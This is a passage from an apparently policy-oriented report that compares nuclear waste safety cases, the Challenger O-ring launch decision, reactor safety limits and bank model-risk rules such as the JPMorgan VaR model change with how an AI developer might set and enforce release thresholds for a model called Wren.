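The groundwater calculation shows why it matters to include the quantifiable uncertainties. Nuclear Waste Services ran it for people who use water from a well. With one fixed value for every quantity, the peak risk was two in a billion a year. When they let the uncertain values vary, the average was four in ten million, 200 times higher. Both are below the guidance level.

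The operator is now much more confident than in 2011 that little water will get through the final cap. Yet it is replacing the interim cap over the old trenches, because monitoring showed that it was working less well than expected and investigators found damage to its waterproof membrane. That damage doesn't prove that the final cap will fail, but it is a good reason to include the cap in the table and to run a case in which it fails early.

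The operator describes the 36 microsieverts in the sediment case as "a little above" the 20 microsieverts that match the guidance level, which understates an 80% difference. The operator has a better defence, which is that the case uses extreme values for every radioactive substance at once, and that combination is unlikely. The same objection applied to Wren when the developer multiplied one upper value by another.

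The main estimate for coastal erosion is also slightly above the guidance level. The peak dose to people using the beach is 11 microsieverts a year from the vaults but 22 from the trenches, a risk of about 1.3 in a million. The operator calls this "consistent with" the guidance level, which is clearly a looser standard than being below it. Under an absolute limit the result would fail, and restricting future deliveries couldn't fix it, because the waste in the trenches is already there. Some flexibility is reasonable, since the health difference between 20 and 22 microsieverts is tiny.

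Elsewhere the operator relies on cautious assumptions. In its main groundwater calculation, it assumes that the waste containers hold nothing back, so better containers could only lower the result. For digging, it uses stylised cases. Someone who drills into the waste and analyses the sample would receive up to 3,700 microsieverts, compared with the short-exposure level of 20,000. Someone living on ground contaminated by construction work would receive up to 2,100 a year, compared with the long-exposure level of 3,000.

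The operator can control the uncertainty about future waste most easily, because even without knowing what will arrive over the next century, it can refuse waste that would take the site over its limits. The Environment Agency made this binding in 2015 with a permit that forbids the site to exceed a radiological capacity calculated from the 2011 safety case. This limit is close to a do-not-cross policy, and it came directly from a risk assessment.

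### What the regulator has asked for

The permit required the operator to submit an updated safety case by 1 May 2026, based on a review of the site's whole life. The operator had to show that it met all the requirements of the latest guidance and had addressed the findings of the Environment Agency's review of the 2011 case. According to Nuclear Waste Services, those findings included 29 "Forward Issues", areas where the Agency wanted further improvement, and a much larger number of recommendations. A second condition required a waste management plan and a safety case for the whole site by the same date.

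Nuclear Waste Services' *Management and Dialogue* (2026) describes four tiers of meetings between the operator and its regulators, from senior strategy down to single technical topics, and regular discussions while the operator was preparing the case. The operator changed some of its methods, including its climate projections, after the Agency commented on them.

After the submission, Nuclear Waste Services plan to keep working on the uncertainties, concentrating on those they can reduce and on the areas where the calculated harm is greatest. For example, they don't yet know whether the finished site will need vents to let out gas. They have calculated the effect of leaving a vent open, and will monitor the parts of the site that have their final cap before deciding. The operator also reviews the safety case every year, with larger reviews at longer intervals or when important new information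 appears. The safety case manager must assess any change to the site that might affect the case before staff make it.

The Environment Agency and its counterparts in Wales and Northern Ireland published a draft replacement for the 2009 guidance in November 2024 and received 77 responses. They hoped to finish it in 2025, then moved the date to 2026, according to the Environment Agency's consultation page, *Regulation of solid radioactive waste disposal facilities*, last updated in October 2025. The operator wrote in May 2026 that the guidance was still under revision, so its new case follows the 2009 version. The agencies say they may amend the draft in response to comments, and the future of the register requirement depends on the final version.

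### What carries over to AI

An AI company can adopt this separation between quantifiable and unquantifiable uncertainty almost unchanged. A measured pass rate belongs in the calculation. Decision-makers should see a statement that the company "cannot rule out" some dangerous ability presented as a judgement, next to the calculated result.

The agencies' treatment of digging also works well for Wren. The developer can't estimate how likely it is that some untried trick defeats all its safeguards, but it can assume that such a trick exists and that every attempt uses it, then calculate the harm. For a full release, the central estimate becomes 4 severe incidents a year, the same as if the developer had published the weights, and far above the tolerance. With 500 vetted customers and 20 attempts a year, it is 20 × 1 × 0.02 = 0.4, just under the tolerance. With the upper value for what Wren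 adds, even the limited release exceeds the tolerance, at 2 a year, so the developer still has to judge how seriously to take the scenario. But limiting the number of customers reduces the expected harm even if every other safeguard fails.

The "balance of likelihood" is riskier to borrow. The repository's operator calculates small doses even for people who dig into the waste, so wrongly dismissing a remote possibility there would probably do limited harm. A company worried that its model could help someone make a biological weapon can't assume the same, so it has a weaker case for setting a scenario aside because it seems unlikely.

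An AI company's register also needs much shorter deadlines than the repository's. The repository's operator had 15 years between major safety cases, and it can spend years on an experiment because the ground under the site changes slowly. An AI company may release another model within months, and attackers adapt to its safeguards.

The regulator is the hardest part for an AI company to copy. The Environment Agency is due to review the technical content of the 2026 case independently, and it can ask for more evidence if it finds the operator's "consistent with" too generous. An AI company can be just as honest in its own register, but the people who decide whether its answers are good enough usually work for the same company.

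## Stop rules in engineering: Challenger and reactor safety limits

NASA also judged its own readiness. On 28 January 1986, after a freezing night, it launched the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart 73 seconds later, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of the booster rockets. NASA had listed that joint as critical, recorded damage to joints like it on earlier flights, and put a formal launch constraint on a similar one. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, known as the Rogers Commission, worked out how the launch went ahead anyway.

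### The Critical Items List

Each booster was a stack of steel cases filled with solid fuel. The joints that workers closed at the launch site were called "field joints". Two rubber O-rings sealed each one, a primary ring and a secondary ring behind it as backup. Morton Thiokol, a contractor in Utah, built the boosters for NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama.

NASA sorted the shuttle's parts by what would happen if they failed under the worst conditions. The failure of a Criticality 1 part could lead to the loss of the shuttle or the crew. A Criticality 1R part ("R" for redundant) had a backup, and both would have to fail to cause the same loss. The failure of a Criticality 2 part could lead to the loss of the mission, and Criticality 3 covered everything else. The Critical Items List described how each Criticality 1 part could fail and what would follow. It resembled a risk register,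 but it also gave a "rationale for retention", the argument for flying with the part as it was.

NASA's rules required most flight systems to be able to suffer one failure and still complete the mission. A part that didn't meet this standard needed a waiver. In November 1980 NASA classed the field joint as 1R, although it acknowledged in the same entry that the joint opened under pressure and that nobody knew whether the secondary ring would then seal. Tests in 1982 convinced Marshall's managers that they couldn't count on the secondary ring, and that December they changed the class to Criticality 1. The list now gave the effect of a leak as "Loss of mission, vehicle and crew".

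NASA headquarters signed the waiver on 28 March 1983, a week before the next launch. Two NASA officials told the Rogers Commission that headquarters approved it so that the launch could go ahead. Michael Weeks, who signed it, denied any connection to the launch. He said people in the programme considered the booster one of their least worrisome parts.

Correcting the list changed very little. Managers at Marshall and Thiokol still treated the secondary ring as a backup in nearly all cases. Staff kept writing "1R" on problem reports, and the Rogers Commission found the old classification still in Marshall's tracking system five weeks after the accident. NASA flew 19 missions under the waiver before *Challenger*.

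### A constraint that one manager could lift

The designers had expected no hot gas to touch the O-rings. On the second shuttle flight, in 1981, gas eroded a primary ring by 0.053 inches. By 1984 Thiokol had calculated that erosion could reach at most 0.090 inches, and in a laboratory test a ring had still sealed with 0.095 inches missing. NASA accepted the erosion on the basis of that margin of about 5%.

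In June 1985, engineers took apart the nozzle joint of a booster that had flown in April. The primary O-ring had eroded by 0.171 inches, nearly twice the maximum thought possible. It had never sealed, and gas had reached the secondary O-ring. In response, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, imposed a launch constraint in July. Under Marshall's definition, a constraint stayed in force until engineers had resolved the problem or had "sufficient rationale" to conclude that it wouldn't occur on the coming flight.

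Mulloy imposed the constraint and then waived it for six consecutive flights. He testified that a constraint meant his team had to "address" the problem at the review before each flight. When the chairman asked whether that meant "think about it", Mulloy said it meant presenting data to show that the latest damage was within past experience and that the earlier analysis still held.

He did have an argument. Before each flight, technicians pumped air between the two rings to check for leaks. At 100 pounds per square inch, the putty protecting the joint could hide a primary ring that wasn't sealing. At 200 pounds, the air would blow through the putty and expose the fault, but it also left holes that hot gas could shoot through at the ring. As the test pressure on the nozzle joint rose from 50 to 100 to 200 pounds, the share of flights with damage there rose from 12% to 56% to 88%. A Thiokol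 engineer testified that the company had realised damage was increasing with pressure.

The constraint also covered only the nozzle joint. Mulloy put no constraint on the field joints, where NASA had officially stopped relying on the backup seal and where the fatal leak later occurred. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Rogers Commission, told him that if the erosion analysis had failed for the nozzle joint, the analysis for the field joint should at least be suspect.

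NASA's procedures required Marshall to report launch constraints to the shuttle programme office in Houston, but Marshall didn't. In December 1985, Marshall asked Thiokol to help close problems that had been open for months. Brian Russell of Thiokol wrote the closure request, although his colleagues were still looking for a repair. When the chairman asked why, Russell said, "Because I was asked to do it." Staff marked the problem as closed on 23 January, five days before the launch. Mulloy testified that this was a mistake and that he had meant to keep it open. As a result, the review papers for *Challenger*'s flight listed no constraint and no waiver.

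### Who had to prove what

On 27 January, forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at launch time. Thiokol's engineers feared that cold rubber would be too stiff to follow the metal as the joint opened. They had tested this in 1985 by squeezing a ring between metal plates and moving the plates apart. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact, and at 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50°F it still hadn't regained contact after ten minutes, when they ended the test.

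That evening they put their case to NASA by teleconference. The coldest launch so far, a year earlier, had a joint temperature of 53°F (12°C), and soot had blown past the primary O-rings in two field joints. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended waiting until the O-rings were at least that warm.

NASA's managers objected that soot had also got past a ring on a flight at 75°F. They asked Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, to quantify his concern, and he said he couldn't. Mulloy cited two tests in which a ring had sealed at 30°F, though not in a real joint. He also pointed out that the launch commit criteria, the written conditions for a launch, contained no limit on joint temperature. He thought Thiokol was trying to create one on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without one. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said the recommendation appalled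 him, but that he wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice.

Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson kept arguing against the launch. A senior vice president then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers decided among themselves, and Thiokol rejoined the call and recommended launching.

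Lund later told the Rogers Commission that Thiokol had always had to prove it was ready to fly. That night, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", which Thiokol couldn't do. Boisjoly remembered the meeting the same way. Both sides agreed that the data were inconclusive, and reversing the usual burden of proof turned that from a reason to keep the shuttle on the ground into a reason to fly.

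The data also linked cold to joint damage more clearly than anyone in the meeting realised. The managers compared temperatures only for flights with damaged field joints, and saw no pattern because damage had occurred at both 53°F and 75°F. The Rogers Commission included the flights without damage and found that joints had been damaged on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above.

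If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest of 24 flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is 35 in 10,626, or about 1 in 300. The leak check could explain some of this, since all four cold flights came after NASA raised the test pressure on field joints. But six of the 15 flights after that change had damage, and the chance for those 15 alone is still only 1 in 91. These figures slightly overstate the evidence, because the cutoff for "cold" comes from the same data. They also don't prove that a joint would fail at 31°F, its temperature at launch, since no shuttle had flown within 20 degrees of that, but they would have been ample reason to wait.

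NASA did have one numerical temperature limit. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, understood that NASA had qualified the motor only for 40 to 90°F. Mulloy replied that the 40°F minimum applied to the average temperature of the propellant, which was 55°F. McDonald called this asinine because, he said, that much propellant insulates itself so well that hours of extreme cold would change its average temperature by only a few degrees. NASA was therefore within its limit while the O-rings were close to freezing, which shows why a limit has to apply to the part that can fail.

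Mulloy judged that the launch broke no criterion and needed no waiver, so he treated the dispute as settled at his level. The shuttle programme manager, the head of space flight at headquarters and the launch director all testified that they hadn't known of Thiokol's objections. Nobody had invited safety staff to the teleconference. The launch director, Gene Thomas, said that if the criteria had included a 53°F limit, "we wouldn't have launched if it hadn't been 53 degrees". Although he said this with hindsight, it is believable that the limit would have stopped the launch, because he normally used the criteria to decide.

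### Broken rules or a new normal

The simplest explanation is that managers knew about the danger and broke the rules. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, summarises the Rogers Commission's case as roughly that managers knew or should have known the joints were hazardous, and failed to tell senior officials or act promptly. The unreported launch constraint supports this account, as does the Commission's conclusion that Thiokol's managers changed their recommendation to accommodate a major customer.

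The sociologist Diane Vaughan offered a different explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, published on the tenth anniversary of the accident. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* introduces the book. Vaughan called the process the *normalisation of deviance*. Engineers see something the design didn't allow for, study it, find a respectable reason to accept it, and fly again. When nothing goes wrong, what they accepted becomes the standard for judging the next case. In her account, people mostly followed their organisation's procedures, and each exception looked reasonable when they made it.

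Much of the Rogers Commission's evidence fits Vaughan's account. The acceptable amount of erosion rose from zero to 0.090 inches, and NASA kept flying after finding erosion of 0.171 inches. Mulloy agreed when a commissioner suggested to him that the standard had loosened as the damage grew. The physicist Richard Feynman, another commissioner, compared the reasoning to Russian roulette, because each safe flight became an argument for accepting the same risk again.

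In August 1985, Thiokol and Marshall briefed NASA headquarters on the whole history of erosion. The briefing called the lack of a good secondary seal in the field joint "most critical", but concluded that it was safe to keep flying, and the flights continued. The Rogers Commission thought the history alone should have prompted a repair before the next launch. The programme office in Houston had also relaxed its reporting rules in 1983, so Marshall no longer had to pass on most flight safety problems. The briefing and the rule change both count against the explanation that a few managers kept everyone else in the dark.

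The rule-breaking account better explains the night before the launch. The Rogers Commission judged it highly unlikely that the top officials would have launched if they had known all the facts. But Vaughan's account better explains why a joint with known damage was on the launch pad at all. It is also more worrying for anyone who writes stop rules. NASA could have replaced rule-breakers, but conscientious people who have the power to loosen a limit can also weaken it, one reasonable exception at a time.

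### Limits on a reactor

The operator of an American nuclear reactor has much less of that power. The federal regulation *§ 50.36 Technical specifications*, published online in the eCFR, requires every operating licence to include technical specifications based on the plant's safety analysis. In an example from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a safety analysis assumes a maximum coolant pressure of 1,325 psig (pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure), which leads to a limit of the same value. Three kinds of specification matter most here.

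| Specification | What it sets | What happens outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety limit | A bound on a variable, such as pressure, to protect the physical barriers that hold radioactivity in | The operator must shut down the reactor, notify the NRC, and record the cause and the correction. It can't restart until the NRC authorises it. |
| Limiting safety system setting | The point at which automatic protective equipment acts | The equipment must correct the problem before the reactor exceeds a safety limit. If the equipment doesn't work as required, the operator must take appropriate action, which may include a shutdown. |
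| Limiting condition for operation | The minimum equipment and performance that safe operation needs | The operator must shut down or take a remedial action that the specifications allow, until it meets the condition again. |

At the Salem plant in New Jersey, for example, the pressure of the reactor's coolant must not exceed 2,735 psig, about 186 times atmospheric pressure, according to Salem Study System's *TS 2.0 — Safety Limits and LSSS*, an unofficial draft study guide. If the pressure exceeds the limit while the reactor is running or starting up, the operators have one hour to bring it back within the limit and put the plant in "hot standby", in which the reactor is shut down but still hot. If the reactor is already shut down, they have five minutes to reduce the pressure.

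Operators can read a reactor's pressure on a gauge, whereas Mulloy decided for himself what counted as "sufficient rationale" under the launch constraint. The reactor's protective equipment acts automatically, without anyone having to win an argument in a meeting. Operators still have to carry out the shutdown that follows a breach, but the regulation gives them no choice. The NRC then controls the restart, so the reactor stays shut down if the operating company can't explain what happened. On the eve of the *Challenger* launch, the burden of proof fell on the people who wanted to wait, and they couldn't prove their case.

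The comparison is a little unfair to NASA, because it sets what people did at Marshall against what a regulation requires on paper. Operators may not obey a strict rule, and its numbers may be wrong. NASA's written rules were fairly strict too. Under Marshall's definition, every open problem with a Criticality 1 part was a launch constraint until someone resolved it or explained it away. The weakness was the option to explain a problem away, which the rule on reactor safety limits doesn't include.

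A reactor-style limit also depends on knowing what to measure. Nobody at NASA had written a limit for O-ring temperature, and the first serious evidence that one was necessary came only a year before the accident. The reactor regulation partly addresses this problem by requiring a limiting condition for any equipment that operating experience or probabilistic risk assessment has shown to be significant for public safety. On the shuttle, by contrast, experience mostly led NASA to relax limits.

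Under Wren's do-not-cross policy, the developer itself decides when a modified model is ready for another try. The question of who permits a restart also arises when a bank breaches a limit or an AI company promises to pause.

### When stopping is the wrong move

A rigid limit can force a pointless or even dangerous stop. Shutting down an industrial process can itself go wrong, and § 50.36 allows for this at plants that reprocess used nuclear fuel. If such a plant exceeds a safety limit, the operator must take the corrective action in its specifications or shut down the affected part, "unless this action would further reduce the margin of safety". The rule on reactor safety limits has no such exception.

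Reactor rules avoid most needless shutdowns by giving operators limited time to make repairs. According to an NRC letter to plant operators, the standard specifications generally require all the redundant parts of a safety system to be in working order, so that the system still works if one part fails. If one of two pumps breaks, the operator has a fixed time to repair it and must shut down the reactor if that time runs out. In effect, the operator gets a waiver that expires. By contrast, NASA stopped officially counting the shuttle's field joint as having a backup in December 1982, and was still flying with that joint more than three years later.

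If a limit is wrong, the operator can ask to amend the licence, which includes the specifications. The AEC (Atomic Energy Commission), which regulated nuclear plants before the NRC, stated in a guide for reprocessing plants that nobody could change the specifications without its prior approval. An operator therefore can't loosen a limit overnight because a reading is inconvenient. The drawback is that a plant may have to respect a bad limit while it waits for approval.

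The remaining case is an emergency that leaves no time for paperwork. The NRC's *Applicability of License Conditions and Technical Specifications in an Emergency* proposed to let operators take reasonable action that departs from their licence or specifications when an emergency requires it immediately. The NRC's *Clarified Requirements When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* (2008) offered further guidance on such departures. A provision like this is open to abuse if people can declare an emergency whenever a limit is expensive to follow. It is much narrower than Mulloy's waivers, though, because it is meant for immediate dangers, not for keeping to a launch schedule.

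Stopping the *Challenger* launch would have carried little safety risk. The shuttle could have stayed on the pad until a warmer day, though the delay would have cost NASA money. An AI company that hasn't yet released a model is in much the same position. Waiting may lose it customers and deprive people of the model's benefits, but a month's delay doesn't make an unreleased model more dangerous to the public. The case for emergency exceptions is stronger once hospitals or power companies depend on the model, because switching it off could itself cause harm.

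## Model risk and trading limits in banks

A bank cannot directly measure how much money it might lose, so its staff calculate a figure with a mathematical model and compare it with a limit. Anyone who can change the model can therefore change whether the bank is over the limit.

Bank supervisors use "model" to mean a calculation of this kind, and most of these models are nothing like a chatbot. The nearest equivalent at an AI company is the set of tests and estimates it uses to judge how dangerous an AI model is.

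### Model risk

The Federal Reserve (the US central bank) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, which supervises national banks) issued their *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* in 2011. Bankers usually call it SR 11-7, after the number of the Federal Reserve's covering letter. It defines *model risk* as the potential for harm when people base decisions on model results that are wrong or misused.

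A model can be wrong because of bad data, a mistaken assumption or a programming error. A sound model can also do damage if people use it outside the conditions it was designed for. For example, a bank's model of home-loan defaults, built on data from years of rising house prices, could predict well in those years and badly in a slump.

The 2011 definition of a model covers methods that use theories and assumptions to turn data into quantitative estimates, even if the inputs are experts' opinions. Wren's risk calculation, with its estimated percentages, would probably count.

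### What a bank keeps, and who decides

Under the 2011 guidance, a bank should be able to show its supervisors roughly the following.

| Record | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Inventory | Every model in use, in development or recently retired, with its purpose, its restrictions, any exceptions to policy, the people responsible and the dates of validation |
| Development record | The theory, data and assumptions behind the model, and the tests its developers ran, in enough detail for a newcomer to follow |
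| Validation report | What the validators checked, the weaknesses they found, and whether the model needs changes or extra controls |
| Limits on use | Where staff may use the model and under what conditions |
| Monitoring record | Comparisons of the model's estimates with real outcomes, changes to its code, and cases where staff overrode it |

*Validation* means checking that a model works as intended. The validators generally shouldn't be people who built or use the model, or who have a stake in whether it passes. They examine its design, monitor it in use, and compare its results with actual outcomes.

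The Federal Reserve and OCC wanted validators to provide "effective challenge", which depends on their incentives, competence and influence. Separate reporting lines help, but the two agencies thought what validators did was better evidence of independence. For example, a supervisor could look for cases in which validators had made the bank change a model or stop using it.

The guidance divides responsibility for models among several groups and gives no one person the power to approve them all. The board or its delegates approve the model risk policy. The business unit that uses a model owns it and must get it validated and approved. Risk-control staff can restrict its use, and internal auditors check whether everyone followed the policy. If validators find significant deficiencies, the bank should either not use the model or use it only under very tight constraints until the deficiencies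 are fixed.

Risk-control staff may let a business unit use a model temporarily without the usual validation. The guidance says that this power should have controls, such as a deadline for finishing the validation and limits on the model's use until then. An exception with these controls is closer to the fixed time a reactor operator has for repairs than to NASA's waivers before *Challenger*.

### What changed in April 2026

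On 17 April 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, replaced SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, keeps the ideas of effective challenge, validation and monitoring, but is less demanding for banks.

| | 2011 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | Banks that the Federal Reserve or OCC supervised, with simpler practices for small ones. The FDIC adopted the guidance in 2017. | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets |
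| Definition of a model | Includes quantitative methods of any complexity | Includes only complex methods, and excludes simple arithmetic such as that in spreadsheets |
| Materiality | Models with more effect on decisions need more rigorous treatment | Depends on the model's purpose and on how much the bank relies on its results. An immaterial model may need only identification and monitoring. |
| Validation before use | Expected. If a lack of data prevents it, the bank should say so and add other controls. | Usual, but an urgent business need may justify using the model first, with extra controls |
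| Later reviews | At least once a year | As often as suits the model |
| Legal force | Supervisors expected banks' policies to be consistent with the guidance | No enforceable standards, and no supervisory criticism for failing to comply |

The agencies made the change mainly because banks and models differ. A team that spends weeks validating a trivial model has less time for one that could cause the bank to fail. The new approach to materiality addresses this problem. However, the bank decides which models are immaterial, and it may realise only after a loss that it chose wrongly.

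The new exception for urgent business needs is harder to defend. A bank is most likely to claim urgency when a deal or deadline makes it reluctant to wait for a validation that might find problems. Under the 2026 guidance, the bank should warn the people affected and consider limiting the model's use, but the guidance no longer includes a suggested deadline for finishing the validation.

It also gives less weight to organisational structure. People who challenge a model still need "sufficient independence", but the agencies now say that the quality of validation depends on its rigour, not on how the bank organises its risk staff.

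The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) bulletin confirms that the guidance has no binding requirements. In effect, supervisors can't punish a bank just for ignoring it. But they can act if poor management of model risk leads the bank to break the law or engage in "unsafe or unsound practices".

An AI company that copied the 2026 definition of a model could leave out its most important calculation. Wren's central estimate multiplies three numbers, so it might be treated as simple arithmetic rather than as a model. The version that draws thousands of values from probability distributions would be more likely to qualify, although both support the same release decision.

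### Generative and agentic AI

A footnote in the 2026 guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which takes actions. The agencies say they excluded both because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers other kinds of AI, such as a system that scores loan applications.

Novelty is a strange reason to ask less of banks, since the 2011 guidance said that extra controls were particularly relevant for new models that a bank couldn't yet validate properly. In the agencies' defence, some of the usual checks fit these systems poorly. A bank can compare a forecast loss with the actual loss, but it has no comparable figure for a chatbot's conversation. The agencies also say that a bank's own risk management should guide how it controls anything outside the guidance, which leaves each bank to work out its own standard.

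The agencies said in April that they planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. In May, the law firm Goodwin (2026) still described it as forthcoming. There was no sign of it by mid-November. In a separate request, the FDIC asked for comments on how it examines banks' information technology, including their response to AI threats, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*.

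Meanwhile, supervisors have been questioning banks directly. *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (Khaleej Times, 2026), a Reuters story based on unnamed sources, reports that the three agencies' questions in October included what limits banks put on AI agents, who approves the agents' actions and how a bank would shut an agent down.

The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) bulletin followed on 4 November, with a framework for its examiners. The title uses the federal government's current name for AI in general. The OCC suggests in the framework that controls should depend mainly on what could go wrong, not on how sophisticated the system is. A simple agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced one that only helps staff draft documents.

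The National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* (2026) points out that the framework covers the technologies the April guidance left out but creates no new requirements. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) highlights the framework's warning that a single validation check may not be enough for a system that answers the same question differently each time, or that changes when a supplier updates it. AI developers have the same problem with their own release tests.

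### Risk appetite and limits

Even with a well-validated model, a bank has to decide how much risk to accept. In November 2013, the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators, published principles for this decision. Under these principles, a bank's board should approve a *risk appetite statement*, a written account of how much risk, and of what kinds, the bank is willing to take to meet its business goals.

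A bank's risk appetite has to fit within its *risk capacity*, the most risk it could take before it ran short of the capital or cash that regulators require. Managers then divide the appetite into limits for business units and types of risk. If a bank could lose $10 billion before breaching its capital requirements, its board might accept a possible loss of $4 billion and allow the trading business $1 billion of that.

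Risk appetite is similar to risk tolerance, but banks make money by taking risks, so a risk appetite statement also covers the risks a bank wants to take.

A hard limit requires traders to reduce their positions or get recorded permission to exceed it. Many limits use *value at risk* (VaR), an estimate of the most a portfolio should lose on most days. If the one-day VaR at 95% confidence is $100 million, traders can expect to lose more than that on about one day in 20. VaR doesn't show how much they would lose on those days.

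This makes VaR fairly easy to check by *back-testing*, which means comparing a model's forecasts with later results. Losses should exceed a 95% VaR on 12 or 13 days out of 250 trading days. If daily gains and losses follow a bell curve centred on zero, and a faulty model reports half the true VaR, losses would exceed the reported figure on about 51 of those days. Careful validators would notice within a few months, but a bank can lose a lot of money in that time.

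### JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office

JPMorgan Chase's Chief Investment Office invested deposits that the bank hadn't lent out. In London, it also traded credit derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers repay their debts. One trader's positions were so large that others in the market called him the London Whale. The bank lost $6.2 billion on these trades in 2012, according to a Senate inquiry reported in the Los Angeles Times (2013). *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), from the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, is the inquiry's bipartisan staff report.

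In January 2012, the office went over its VaR limit. At the end of the month, the bank switched to a new VaR model, which roughly halved the measured risk and brought the office back under the limit without the traders having to sell anything. According to Mother Jones' *I Can’t Keep This Going*, approval for changes to how the bank measured risk went up to its chief executive, Jamie Dimon.

Suppose a trading desk has a VaR of $130 million and a limit of $100 million, and a new model halves the measured VaR.

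| | Old model | New model, same limit | New model, limit also halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured VaR | $130 million | $65 million | $65 million |
| Limit | $100 million | $100 million | $50 million |
| Result | 30% over | 35% under | 30% over |

The desk holds the same contracts in all three columns and could lose just as much. The board set the $100 million limit using figures from the old model. If it keeps that limit after the switch, it lets traders take about twice as much risk without voting to do so.

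If the old model overstated the risk, the board's limit was stricter than it intended, and keeping the same limit under the new model would be right. Banks also replace models for good reasons, and a lower risk figure doesn't prove manipulation. But the bank needs evidence that the new model is better before using it to end a breach, and the people in breach shouldn't make that decision.

An error in JPMorgan's new model lowered its risk estimate. The bank's own investigation found that staff ran the model through a series of spreadsheets and copied data between them by hand. One formula divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new values instead of their average. This halved the result and made the market look less volatile than it was. If a rate rose from 2% to 3%, for example, the spreadsheet gave 1 ÷ 5 = 0.2 instead of 1 ÷ 2.5 = 0.4.

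The Federal Reserve and OCC had warned about this only nine months earlier, in their 2011 guidance. They described spreadsheets as "particularly prone to model risk" and asked banks to let only approved people change a model's code. They also observed that a model's users are less likely to question a result that favours them.

The office continued to breach its other limits under the new VaR model. Mother Jones reports that the subcommittee counted 330 breaches in the first four months of 2012. The total covers several kinds of limit and includes repeated breaches, so it doesn't mean 330 separate bad decisions. According to a passage of the Senate report quoted by Common Dreams (2013), managers, risk staff and traders routinely received reports of the breaches, but the breaches didn't lead to an in-depth review. If people can exceed a limit hundreds of times without having to act, it works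 only as a warning.

In February 2012, one much more alarming measure projected a possible loss of $6.3 billion, which a senior risk manager dismissed as "garbage", according to ABI's *Senate Panel Says JPMorgan Misled Regulators and Investors*. The projection proved almost exactly right, but that was partly luck, and a single outcome can't show that a measure is reliable. It also measured something different from one-day VaR, so the two figures didn't have to match. Even so, a projected loss that large was a good reason to find out what had produced the figure before dismissing it.

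The traders also influenced the loss figures. Mother Jones reports that managers pressed them to change how they calculated losses so as to understate them by about $660 million over several months. Back-testing can't expose a bad VaR forecast if someone has also adjusted the losses used to check it.

### What an AI company could copy

An AI company could have its danger tests validated by people who didn't write them and aren't pushing for the launch. Wren's developer pays an outside firm to run its do-not-cross test, but nobody independent has yet checked whether the test measures the right thing or whether the arithmetic in the risk register is correct. A validator would check both, and would need the power to keep a flawed test out of the release decision until someone had fixed it.

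Validators should also question claims that an estimate is cautious. The 2011 guidance asks banks to define and measure their caution, because an extreme value from the wrong probability distribution may not be cautious. Wren's 95% upper value for the average number of incidents depends on a lognormal distribution that the team assumed.

An inventory would take little work to produce. It could list every AI model in use, including those available only to employees, along with each model's permitted uses, tests, any exceptions and the deadline for retesting it. Banks list a variation of a model separately if it needs its own validation, and an AI company could do the same when it retrains a model or gives it new tools. The inventory should also have separate entries for the tests and the software that scores them, so that if a scoring program turns out to be faulty, staff can find every release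 decision that relied on it.

The JPMorgan case is the strongest argument for controlling changes to how risk is measured. An AI company can make a model look safer by giving testers less computing time, rewriting the scoring rules or redefining an attempt. In Wren's case, counting each try as a whole campaign would cut the upper result from nearly 8 incidents a year to 0.2, with no change to the model.

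The company should therefore run the old and new tests side by side on the same AI model, and keep using the old result until an independent validator has approved the new test. If the new test gives consistently lower scores, whoever set the threshold has to decide whether to lower it too. The record should show who asked for the change and whether the AI model was close to the limit at the time. Banks already use a version of this side-by-side method, because the 2011 guidance recommends comparing the forecasts of an original model and its adjusted version with real outcomes.

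### Where the comparison fails

A bank can check its VaR against market results every trading day. An AI company has no comparable record for the worst harms. Suppose a developer estimates that its AI model adds a one in 10,000 chance per year of a catastrophe. Ten years without one would do little to confirm that estimate, because even if the true risk were 100 times higher, at 1% a year, there would still be about a 90% chance of no catastrophe in that time. The company can back-test its smaller predictions, such as how often users will get past the model's refusals, but accuracy on those is weak evidence that its estimates for rare disasters are right.

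Banks also hold capital to absorb losses, and the 2011 guidance suggests holding an additional cushion for model risk. JPMorgan absorbed its $6.2 billion loss and stayed in business. An AI developer could set money aside for compensation, but money can't reverse an attack on a hospital, and most of the people harmed would have had no say in the risk. An AI company that set limits the way banks do would probably be too permissive about the gravest harms, because banks assume that somebody can afford the loss.

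Supervisors keep examiners at the largest banks year-round, with access to internal reports and the power to demand changes. AI developers have no equivalent, though outside audit of their work is starting to appear. But the examiners at JPMorgan didn't prevent the losses. Dawn recounts that Senate investigators found the OCC knew about the limit breaches and the change of model and raised no concerns at the time. According to Mother Jones, OCC officials told the Senate they had been concentrating on parts of the bank they considered riskier. The bank was also difficult to supervise. Treasury & Risk (2013) reported that an examiner recalled executives yelling at OCC staff and calling them "stupid". An AI company that invites outsiders in would need to decide beforehand which reports they must read and which findings would require it to stop.

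## The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025

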